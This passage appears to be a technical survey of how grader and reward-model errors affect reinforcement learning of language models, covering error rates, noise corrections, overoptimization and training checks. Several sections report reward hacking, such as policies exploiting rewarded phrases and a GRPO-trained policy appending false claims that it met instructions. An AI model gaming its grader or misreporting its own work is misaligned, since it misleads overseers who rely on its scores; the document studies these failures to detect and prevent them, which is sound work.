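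Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, of which 30% are correct, and the grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Wrong | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

The grader passes 31% of the answers, and 77% of those passes are correct (240 of 310). It misgrades 130 answers, but its pass rate is still close to the true share of correct answers because it passes nearly as many wrong answers as it fails correct ones. The same happened with DeepSeek-V3 on QEDBench.

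Anyone who knows the two error rates can work back from the pass rate to the true share:

pass rate = FPR + J × share correct, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Youden's index, J, is 1 − FPR − FNR, where FPR is the share of wrong answers the grader passes and FNR is the share of correct answers it rejects. Here the grader passes 31% of answers, its FPR is 0.1 and its J is 0.7, so the share correct is (0.31 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.30. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes correct and wrong answers equally often. Accuracy can hide this difference, because a grader that rejects everything judges 70% of these answers correctly but has a J of 0.

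### Estimating the two rates

The evaluator labels a random sample of the policy's answers, then counts the grader's mistakes separately for correct and wrong answers. A sample of 100 answers from this policy would contain only about 30 correct ones, so the false-negative rate would have a 95% interval of about ±14 points. With 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the intervals shrink to ±8 points for the false-negative rate and ±6 for the false-positive rate. Even then, the recovered figure of 30% could be off by about 7 points.

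Measuring rare errors takes many more labels. If the false-positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives in n wrong answers is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so a grader that accepts none of 100 wrong answers could still have a false-positive rate of about 3%. A grader with that rate would reward about 540 wrong answers in a training run with 25,600 answers, 70% of them wrong. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 wrong answers with no false positives, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

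These counts assume that the grader's mistakes are independent, but mistakes on answers to the same question often occur together. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures within groups of eight answers. At that level, 800 labelled answers from 100 questions provide about as much information as 170 independent ones, so labelling a few answers to each of many questions is better.

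Labelling only the answers that passed, or only those that failed, measures the share of those verdicts that are mistaken, which differs from the false-positive or false-negative rate. In the worked case, 23% of the passed answers are wrong, but the false-positive rate is 10%. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct. If that checker accepted no wrong answers and passed 31% of all answers, its false-negative rate would be 46%. If it passed 80%, the rate would be 9%. An evaluator can recover both rates by labelling random samples of passes and failures, then weighting each sample by that group's share of all answers.

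Measured error rates differ widely between graders. The rates below come from Gupta and Joshi's survey, and the last column applies them to a policy whose answers are correct 30% of the time.

| Grader | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Passes that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 52% |
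| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 93% |

The reward model's low false-positive rate may not hold in training, because its test set used artificially corrupted solutions as the wrong answers.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold reduces false positives but rejects more correct answers. In the table below, scores for both wrong and correct answers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for wrong answers and 2.12 for correct ones, chosen so that a threshold of 1.28 gives the error rates in the worked case.

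| Threshold | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Answers passed | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 50% | 57% |
| 1.06 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 36% | 72% |
| 1.28 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 31% | 77% |
| 2.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 18% | 91% |
| 2.33 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 13% | 95% |

J is highest at a threshold of 1.06, halfway between the two means, and changes little from there to 1.28. The share of passed answers that are correct keeps rising with the threshold, but at 2.33 the grader rejects more than half of the correct answers.

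In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) applied a threshold to reward-model scores in this way and estimated the error rates from a small labelled set with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. A balanced set is efficient because it provides the same number of answers for estimating each rate. The evaluator should choose the threshold on separate data, as with a judge's instructions.

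### The training signal in GRPO

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how a grader's errors weaken training with GRPO. They assume that the grader errs at random, at rates that depend only on whether the answer is correct. In the worked case, correct answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward and divides by the same standard deviation σ. The mean cancels when we compare correct with wrong answers, which leaves

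average advantage if correct − average advantage if wrong = ((1 − FNR) − FPR) / σ = J / σ.

For a pass-or-fail reward, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the pass rate. Here σ is 0.46, so the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers is 0.7 / 0.46 = 1.51. With a perfect grader it would be 2.18, so the errors remove about 31% of the signal. Every accepted answer, correct or wrong, gets an advantage of about +1.49. Training can still work because correct answers average +1.06 and wrong ones −0.45. These figures use the policy's overall pass rate; in a group of eight answers, the mean and standard deviation vary by chance.

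Let p be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of the model, with only one correct and one wrong way to answer, p changes at the rate

−η (J / σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. The direction depends only on the sign of J:

- If J is positive, p falls towards 0.
- If J is zero, correct and wrong answers get the same average advantage, so the policy changes only by chance.
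- If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than correct ones, and training makes them more probable until they take over.

More training therefore can't make up for a J of zero or below.

Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the unit tests' verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, with eight answers per group and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems.

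| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row, but the collapse at J = −0.1 is larger than the theory predicts. At the starting accuracy, the formula predicts a push only about a fifteenth as strong as a perfect grader's. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing policies write longer answers, which the software cuts off and scores as zero. These extra false negatives would make the true J lower than −0.1.

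The two settings with J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how fast the policy learns. When the policy solves few problems, a grader with only false negatives passes few solutions, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies the signal. At the starting accuracy, J/σ is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. This agrees with the better result for false negatives, though many groups of eight would contain no passes, and the policy would learn nothing from them.

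### Slower learning or a lower end point

In the model used by Rad and colleagues, random errors slow training but don't change where it ends, provided J is positive. They estimate that J = 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, but their formula implies a larger slowdown late in training. With the worked case's error rates, progress is 69% as fast as with a perfect grader when the policy is right 30% of the time, 47% as fast at 90%, and 17% as fast at 99%. With a perfect grader, σ shrinks as nearly all answers pass, which magnifies the remaining signal, but false negatives keep σ large.

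The experiments can't confirm that the end points are the same, because the runs with positive J stopped while their accuracy was still rising. Either way, a developer with a fixed budget would get a worse policy.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, training on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy than training on clean ones. For a question that the starting policy answers correctly 30% of the time, their formula with a penalty weight of 0.5 gives a final accuracy of almost 100% for a perfect grader and 91% for the worked case. With a much weaker penalty, both are close to 100%. Rad and colleagues reach a compatible result when they add the penalty to their model, so the two papers' results conflict less than their headline claims suggest.

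### Backward and forward corrections

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to use known error rates during training. The backward correction replaces each reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, with

(r − FPR) / J.

In the worked case, a pass becomes a reward of (1 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes (0 − 0.1) / 0.7 = −0.14. A correct answer then receives 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0, the same as with a perfect grader. Individual rewards are still wrong, and they become noisier as J approaches zero because the formula divides by J, here 0.7.

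The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It multiplies the update for each accepted answer by FNR and for each rejected answer by FNR − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 here. These weights average 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones. The policy's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of wrong answers raises that of correct ones. Cai and colleagues prove that the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect grader.

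Neither correction survives GRPO's standard normalisation. Take a group of eight answers with two passes:

| | Pass | Fail | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Backward correction | 1.29 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.62 | +1.73 | −0.58 |

Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. When GRPO only subtracts the mean, the factor 1/J remains, but it acts like a higher learning rate. The forward weights are the original rewards minus 0.8, so subtracting the group mean cancels that correction.

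Cai and colleagues point this out and change how they compute advantages. For the backward correction, they subtract the mean reward of the other answers in the group and don't divide by the group's standard deviation. For the forward correction, they don't subtract a group mean. If all eight answers fail, ordinary GRPO makes no update, while the forward correction lowers the probability of all eight, with a weight of −0.8.

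The algebra also shows that when error rates are constant, the uncorrected rewards already produce updates in the right direction on average, so any benefit of the corrections must come from changing the size or stability of the updates.

### What the corrections achieved

Cai and colleagues first trained models on maths problems with artificial grading errors, at the same rates as in the worked case. Both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with perfect rewards. But the uncorrected runs used ordinary GRPO, so the comparison combines the effect of using the error rates with the effect of the new advantage calculation. A run with the new calculation but without the error rates would separate the two effects.

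The corrections were also tested with wrong error rates. The forward correction's results barely changed when the assumed false-negative rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 (the true rate was 0.2). This partly follows from the method, because changing the assumed rate only shifts every weight by the same constant. The backward correction still worked when the assumed rate was too low but did worse when it was too high. Raising the assumed false-negative rate from 0.2 to 0.3 widens the gap between a pass and a fail from 1.43 to 1.67, which makes the updates larger and noisier.

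For real errors, they used a rule-based maths checker and estimated its false-negative rate during training. They sent a random 10% of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language-model verifier, and scaled up the number it judged correct. In the worked case, if TinyV made no mistakes, it would find 6 correct answers among the 69 it rechecked, which scales up to about 60. Their formula counts every accepted answer as correct, so it would estimate a false-negative rate of 60 / (60 + 310) = 16% instead of the true 20%. The formula suits rule-based checkers, which rarely accept wrong answers, but it would be less reliable for a lenient judge.

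The table shows average accuracy over six maths tests. In the appeals column, TinyV's decisions change the reward but the developers apply no correction.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based reward | TinyV as the judge | Rule plus appeals | Appeals plus forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
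| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain rule-based reward. Appeals alone did worse than the plain reward for three of the four models, so recovering wrongly rejected answers doesn't explain the gain. When Cai and colleagues instead counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right, two of the four models did slightly worse with the correction than with the plain reward.

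El Mansouri and colleagues report larger gains from correcting for a reward model's estimated error rates, up to 6.7 points in maths and 1.5 in code. In tests with artificial errors, their corrected Llama-3.2-1B did better than the same model trained on perfect rewards. Removing errors can't explain that result, so either the correction also changes training in some other way or the difference is partly luck. Gupta and Joshi add that these experiments left out ratio clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can change an answer's probability. In a short test, restoring it raised the uncorrected result by about 6 points.

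### When error rates aren't constant

An average error rate can hide questions on which the grader does worse than chance. In the worked case, a false-negative rate of 0.2 could mean that the grader rejects a fifth of the correct answers to every question. It could also mean that a fifth of the questions have a wrong reference answer, and that the grader rejects every correct answer to those questions but none to the rest. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 throughout, J would then be −0.1 on the faulty questions and 0.9 on the others. Because GRPO compares answers to the same question, it would push the policy towards wrong answers on the faulty questions.

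Grading errors do less harm if the policy learns skills that carry over between questions. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so one model's tolerance for errors doesn't reliably predict another's.

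Error rates also depend on answer format. Cai and colleagues tested this with a false-negative rate of 0.05 for some formats and 0.45 for others, plus a false-positive rate of 0.2. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while the backward and forward corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. J was positive for both groups of formats, so under the simple theory uncorrected training should have helped. The result may reflect unstable training as much as errors in the rewards. In another experiment, training with uncorrected noise cut Llama-3.2-3B's score on a school science test from 73.9% to 43.9%, although the training used only maths.

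A policy can adapt to grading errors that depend on an answer's format. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker wrongly rejected correct answers in English. Switching languages to avoid these false negatives does little damage if users accept answers in Chinese.

A grader's error rates can also change as the policy improves. According to Gupta and Joshi, a verifier without reference answers accepted 32% of wrong answers from a weak model but 83% from a strong one. It rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. If the 83% and 49% rates applied to the same set of answers, J would be −0.32. These figures come from fixed sets of answers, and how fast the rates change during training is largely unknown.

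### Errors that a policy can learn

The policy can't learn to exploit random false positives, but if the grader accepts every answer containing a certain phrase, the policy can learn to use that phrase. Suppose 1% of the wrong answers in the worked case contain such a phrase. The false-positive rate rises only from 0.10 to 0.109, and J falls from 0.70 to 0.69. But wrong answers with the phrase always pass, so they get an average advantage of +1.47, while correct answers pass 80% of the time and get an average advantage of +1.04. A positive J therefore doesn't guarantee that training will favour correct answers over every kind of wrong answer.

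When a grader wrongly rewards answers that contain a particular phrase, whether the phrase spreads depends partly on how often the policy already writes it. Gupta and Joshi summarise experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. The harm was roughly proportional to the phrase's advantage multiplied by its initial frequency. Rewarding wrong answers that contained "python" cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%, while rewarding those that opened with "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. When the checker made the error only half the time, the policy didn't learn to exploit it.

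Models can also learn to exploit errors in ordinary checkers. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on rewards from constraint-checking functions like the one that passed "No. 0 1 2 3 4". The models went from meeting the constraints on 27.0% of prompts to meeting them on 44.9%, while the average quality of their responses fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

Their remedy adds a small bonus when a response is about as probable, given the request alone, as the untrained model's own responses. More probable responses get no reward at all, because policies otherwise learned to repeat predictable phrases. With this reward, constraint satisfaction reached 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59. This keeps the responses useful but gives up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction.

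### Where studies agree and conflict

According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, the kind of error a grader makes affects training more than how often it errs. Random errors usually just delay progress, but a policy that learns to trigger an error can stop improving or get worse. This resolves an apparent conflict between two papers. Plesner and colleagues, who found that an imperfect verifier is good enough, flipped rewards at random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, which rewarded errors the policy already tended to make. The forward correction failed in that experiment even with the true error rates, because it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass.

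Plesner and colleagues recommend choosing the grader whose accepted answers are most reliable, while Rad and colleagues recommend choosing the one that maximises J. In the threshold table above, accepted answers are most reliable at a threshold of 2.33, but the gap J/σ is only 1.21 there, compared with 1.51 at 1.28. A threshold near 1.28 is therefore better if the errors are random. If the policy could learn to produce the wrong answers that pass, a threshold of 2.33 may be worth the slower training.

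The effect of random rewards is also in dispute. Random rewards have a J of zero, but they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: a side effect of ratio clipping, test questions in the model's original training data, and the general strength of the starting model. Of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so some of the evidence on tolerance to errors may not apply to other models.

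Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. An evaluator should also break the rates down by question and format, and read the wrong answers that passed. In the example with the rewarded phrase, a sample of 100 wrong answers would be too small to detect a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.10 to 0.109. Someone reading the 76 accepted wrong answers out of 1,000 would be more likely to notice that seven of them share a phrase.

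## Checking whether ranking accuracy predicts training results

A developer choosing a grader for training needs to know which one will produce the best policy. The direct test is to train one policy with each candidate grader and compare the results, but this takes far more compute than scoring a fixed set of answers. Both PPE and RewardBench 2 include such training runs, which show how well a ranking test can replace them.

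### Nine reward models and one starting policy

Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of a better and a worse answer. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the policy in training, the loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(better) / π₀(better)) − log(π(worse) / π₀(worse))]),

where β controls how closely the policy stays to its start. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of a reward model's score. The reward model only chooses the pairs, before training begins.

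The researchers collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored all the answers with nine reward models. To build training pairs for each reward model, they used its top-scoring answer to each prompt as the better answer and an answer from a randomly chosen rank as the worse one. The nine policies trained on these pairs then ran on Chatbot Arena for six days alongside untrained models, and users cast 12,190 votes.

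| Reward model | Average accuracy on PPE correctness | Lowest of the five benchmarks | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 59% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 55% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60% | 44% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 55% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 54% | 1189 |
| None (untrained policy) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 52% | 1176 |
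| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 53% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63% | 57% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 49% | 1172 |

On this scale, the 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means users would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored below the untrained one, but the differences are within the margin of error of about 10 points.

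The correlation between these results and the reward models' PPE scores reached 0.77. Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor, and MATH was the best of the correctness benchmarks. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 language models in PPE predicted almost nothing about the results. Scores on the first RewardBench correlated negatively with the results, but the researchers had picked the nine models from its high scorers, so their scores varied little.

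A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted training results better than its average scores did. The researchers put each category of human votes on a common scale and gradually increased the weight on the model's weakest categories. The correlation with training results rose for nearly every measure, peaking at 0.80 for accuracy.

Nine reward models are too few to settle any of this. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measures inflates the correlation. For average correctness, the figures in the table give a correlation of 0.60, which falls to 0.33 without Athene-RM-70B. The lowest-benchmark column has a correlation of 0.17, or 0.29 with the benchmarks on a common scale, so the weak-domain result doesn't hold for correctness. The main reason is InternLM2-7B, which trained the third-best policy despite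 scoring below chance on short programs. Short programs were probably rare among the training prompts, and a reward model's weakness does little harm on questions the policy rarely trains on.

The experiment also uses only one starting policy, and DPO doesn't score the answers that the policy generates during training. Frick and colleagues note that methods that do may need different qualities in a reward model.

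### Good selection and a plateau in training

Malik and colleagues tested selection and training separately. For selection, they applied the best-of-16 procedure described earlier to seven tests of maths, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 correlated with the average best-of-16 result at 0.87. The factuality domain was the best single predictor overall, and the maths domain predicted maths and coding results especially well.

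The training experiments used 17 reward models and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Like GRPO, PPO scores the policy's new answers at every step, but it estimates the expected score with a second trained model instead of a group average. The starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to train worse policies. But all the reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the policy to about the level of the DPO version, so a gap of almost 19 points in ranking accuracy made little difference.

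Part of the plateau may come from how the researchers reported results. They reported the score of the best intermediate checkpoint (saved copy of the policy) across several training settings, so a reward model whose policy peaked and then collapsed could get the same score as one whose policy kept its gains.

The plateau holds only for reward models that matched the policy. Results dropped significantly when the reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tulu model, even if it ranked well on RewardBench 2. They also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's recipe to one's own policy, rather than using the finished reward model.

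This mismatch was narrower than "different model families" suggests, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct come from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Training can also work with a wider mismatch. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026), training Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with a Llama-based Skywork reward model raised its MATH500 accuracy from 37.2% to 51.4%, about the same as training with an answer key (50.4%). A different lineage is therefore a good reason to run a training test, but it doesn't rule a grader out.

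Other evidence on whether ranking accuracy predicts training results is weak. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) ranked six reward models by how well they recognise a user's personal preferences, then used each for best-of-16 and PPO with a policy of half a billion parameters. The rank correlation between accuracy and results was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. With six models, a random order would produce correlations at least that high about a third of the time for the first and a quarter for the second. The paper points out that each accuracy is based on roughly a thousand pairs, but more pairs can't make up for having only six reward models.

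### Why selection and training can disagree

Best-of-16 depends only on which of 16 answers gets the highest score, and all 16 come from a fixed policy. Reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between scores, and each update changes the answers the reward model scores next. DPO falls between the two because it trains the policy but takes all its preference pairs from the starting policy's answers.

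Liu and Wang trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO and GRPO, using the same four graders. The table compares the graders' ranking accuracy, averaged over preference tests, with the trained models' average score on four tests of instruction following and chat.

| Grader | Ranking accuracy | Policy after DPO | Policy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | | 53.9 | 53.9 |
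| Rubric-RM-8B | 63.9 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 66.3 | 55.5 | 51.8 |
| ReVeR, before reinforcement learning | 68.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| ReVeR, after reinforcement learning | 69.1 | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Rubric-ARM ranks answers better than Rubric-RM, and using it for DPO produced a slightly better policy. Using it for GRPO, however, made the policy worse than no training, and accuracy on one instruction-following test fell from 51.7% to 39.3%. The policy had learned to add favorable claims about its own responses. On another instruction-following test, 133 of its 541 responses ended with a summary or self-assessment, and 56 of those explicitly claimed to meet the instructions, compared with 10 and 1 for the untrained policy.

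The starting policy almost never made such claims, so few of the DPO pairs could reward them. GRPO kept scoring new answers, and any claim that raised the score became more common. ReVeR was less exposed because it runs a program to count words and letters, and a claim can't change the program's result. The table has only one result per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

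### Accurate graders with small score differences

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can rank perfectly and still train a policy very slowly when its scores for the policy's answers have low variance. A less accurate reward model with more varied scores can train a better policy in the same time.

A small model shows why. Suppose a policy has one correct and one wrong way to answer a question and gives the correct answer with probability p. Training raises the log-odds of the correct answer at the rate

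p(1 − p) × (score of correct answer − score of wrong answer).

The variance of the score is p(1 − p) times the square of the same gap, so a small gap means both low variance and slow learning. Suppose ten questions all start at p = 0.5. Grader A ranks the answers to all ten correctly, with a gap of 0.02. Grader B has a gap of 1 but ranks the answers to one question in the wrong order. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

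| Training time | Average accuracy with grader A | Average accuracy with grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50.5% | 67% |
| 40 | 55% | 88% |
| 660 | 90% | 90% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 90% |

Grader A wins in the end, but few developers would train for 16 times as long as grader B needs to reach 88%.

Multiplying grader A's scores by 50 would fix this example. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect, but it also magnifies differences due to style or chance when the answers in a group are all correct. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where common reward models give nearly identical scores to different images for the same prompt. According to the paper, tiny, spurious differences then drive most of the policy's updates, and the scores keep rising while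 the images get worse.

Variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues found that one reward model can give varied scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's, so different policies can need different reward models. A benchmark with fixed answers can't detect this. The choice of questions also affects variance. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) cites methods that drop questions the policy nearly always or nearly never gets right, and extends the idea to rubric scores by adapting the prompts to the policy.

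Developers should measure the variance of a grader's scores within each question and compare graders only on a common scale, such as calibrated probabilities. They should also check that the scores vary with correctness, because random scores can have high variance too.

### Errors that spread during training

Continued training can also favour errors that the test set doesn't contain. Suppose 30% of a policy's answers are correct and score 1, and nearly all the rest contain ordinary errors and score 0. One answer in 10,000 contains an exploit, a rare kind of error that scores 1.5. Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × score), where s measures the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

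| Strength s | Mean score | Correct answers | Answers with the exploit | Pairwise accuracy on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 30% | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 96% | 0.2% | 95% |
| 8 | 1.01 | 98% | 1.8% | 4% |
| 12 | 1.06 | 88% | 12% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 50% | 50% | Near 0 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 12% | 88% | Near 0 |

The mean score rises throughout training, while the share of correct answers peaks and then collapses. A test set with 2,000 wrong answers from the starting policy has a 75% chance of containing no exploit. If it contains none, the grader would rank every test pair correctly before and after training, because the test answers never change. On the policy's new answers, the grader's pairwise accuracy has already fallen to 4% at s = 8, because training has removed almost all the ordinary errors and left the exploits. The harm to the policy is still small at that point.

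Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this kind of curve. They optimised policies against one reward model, the proxy, and used a separate "gold" reward model as the measure of true quality. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are fitted constants. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting policy's. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gold score is back at its starting value when d is e times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. Penalising KL divergence raised the proxy score at a given distance but brought no measurable gain in the gold score.

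DPO doesn't avoid overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

However, an imperfect grader doesn't always cause a decline in true quality. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work on selection at answer time in which true quality could rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

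*Better Call Reward* (2026) shows the decline with labelled answers. It trained a model on legal reasoning with GRPO and tested the model on 84 held-out questions early in the run.

| Step | Reward | Correct answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.001 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.002 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.007 |

The fall from 42 correct answers to 28 is only moderately strong evidence by itself, but the full run confirmed it. On a larger set of 320 questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong over the whole run and four went from wrong to right. The answers had become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The KL divergence was very small at the time of the early fall, so limiting it alone might not have caught the problem.

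Validation results may also fail to predict training results for graders that reason before giving a verdict. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments in which these graders consistently beat answer-only graders on validation tasks. The advantage shrank and often reversed when the researchers used the graders to train policies.

### What to check before training

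The first check uses fresh answers from the policy that will be trained. For example, the developer can sample 16 answers to each of 200 training questions and label them using an answer key or expert judgment. The developer should collect new labels even if the grader did well on an earlier set. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge on 15 code directories until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

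The developer can use these answers to calculate the AUROC within each question, the variance of the scores and best-of-16 accuracy. The developer should also check the top-scored answers separately, because training favours them most. Suppose 60% of all the answers are correct. If 75% of the top four for each question are correct but only 55% of the top two are, the grader probably overrates some kind of error. Someone should read the wrong answers among the top two before training starts.

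The next step is a short training run with the planned algorithm, policy and questions. As in Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, a run with an answer key serves as a ceiling and a run with random rewards as a floor. The share of the possible gain that the grader achieves is

(accuracy with grader − accuracy with random rewards) / (accuracy with answer key − accuracy with random rewards).

If the three runs end at 50%, 42% and 54%, the share is 8/12, or 67%. This share is very uncertain, because with 500 test questions each accuracy has a 95% interval of about ±4.4 points. A paired comparison is more precise, and repeating each run with different random seeds shows how much results vary between runs.

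Training with a reward model can give better results than training with the answer key. Hong and colleagues reached 53.8% on MATH500 with their own reward model, compared with 50.4% for exact matching against the key. The difference could be chance, but exact matching also rejects some correct answers and gives no training signal on groups of solutions that are all correct or all wrong.

The same experiment shows why the training run is worth doing even after checking the reward model on the policy's own answers. Before training, three reward models' scores on the starting policy's answers correlated with correctness at 0.66, 0.69 and 0.69. The policies trained with them reached 51.4%, 50.2% and 53.8%, so the nearly equal correlations did little to predict the order of the results.

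### What to check during training

A short run may end before an exploit has spread, so the developer has to keep checking during the full run. At regular intervals, the current policy answers a fixed set of held-out questions. The developer labels a random sample of these answers to estimate accuracy, and separately labels the highest-scoring ones to look for exploits.

In the exploit example, about two of every 1,000 answers contain the exploit at s = 4, well before accuracy starts to fall. A random sample of 100 answers has a 79% chance of missing it, but labelling the ten highest-scoring answers would find both cases. By s = 8, the 18 highest-scoring answers in 1,000 are all wrong, although overall accuracy is 98%. In practice, the scores of correct answers and exploits overlap more than in this example, so the highest-scoring answers will usually include both.

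The developer should write down the stopping rules before the run, when there are no rising scores to argue for continuing. A reasonable set is:

- Pause if the top-scored answers are correct less often than the average answer, and read the wrong ones.
- Pause if length, formatting or a recurring phrase changes sharply between checks.
- Stop if accuracy has fallen clearly below its best value while the mean score has risen, and a second set of questions confirms the fall.

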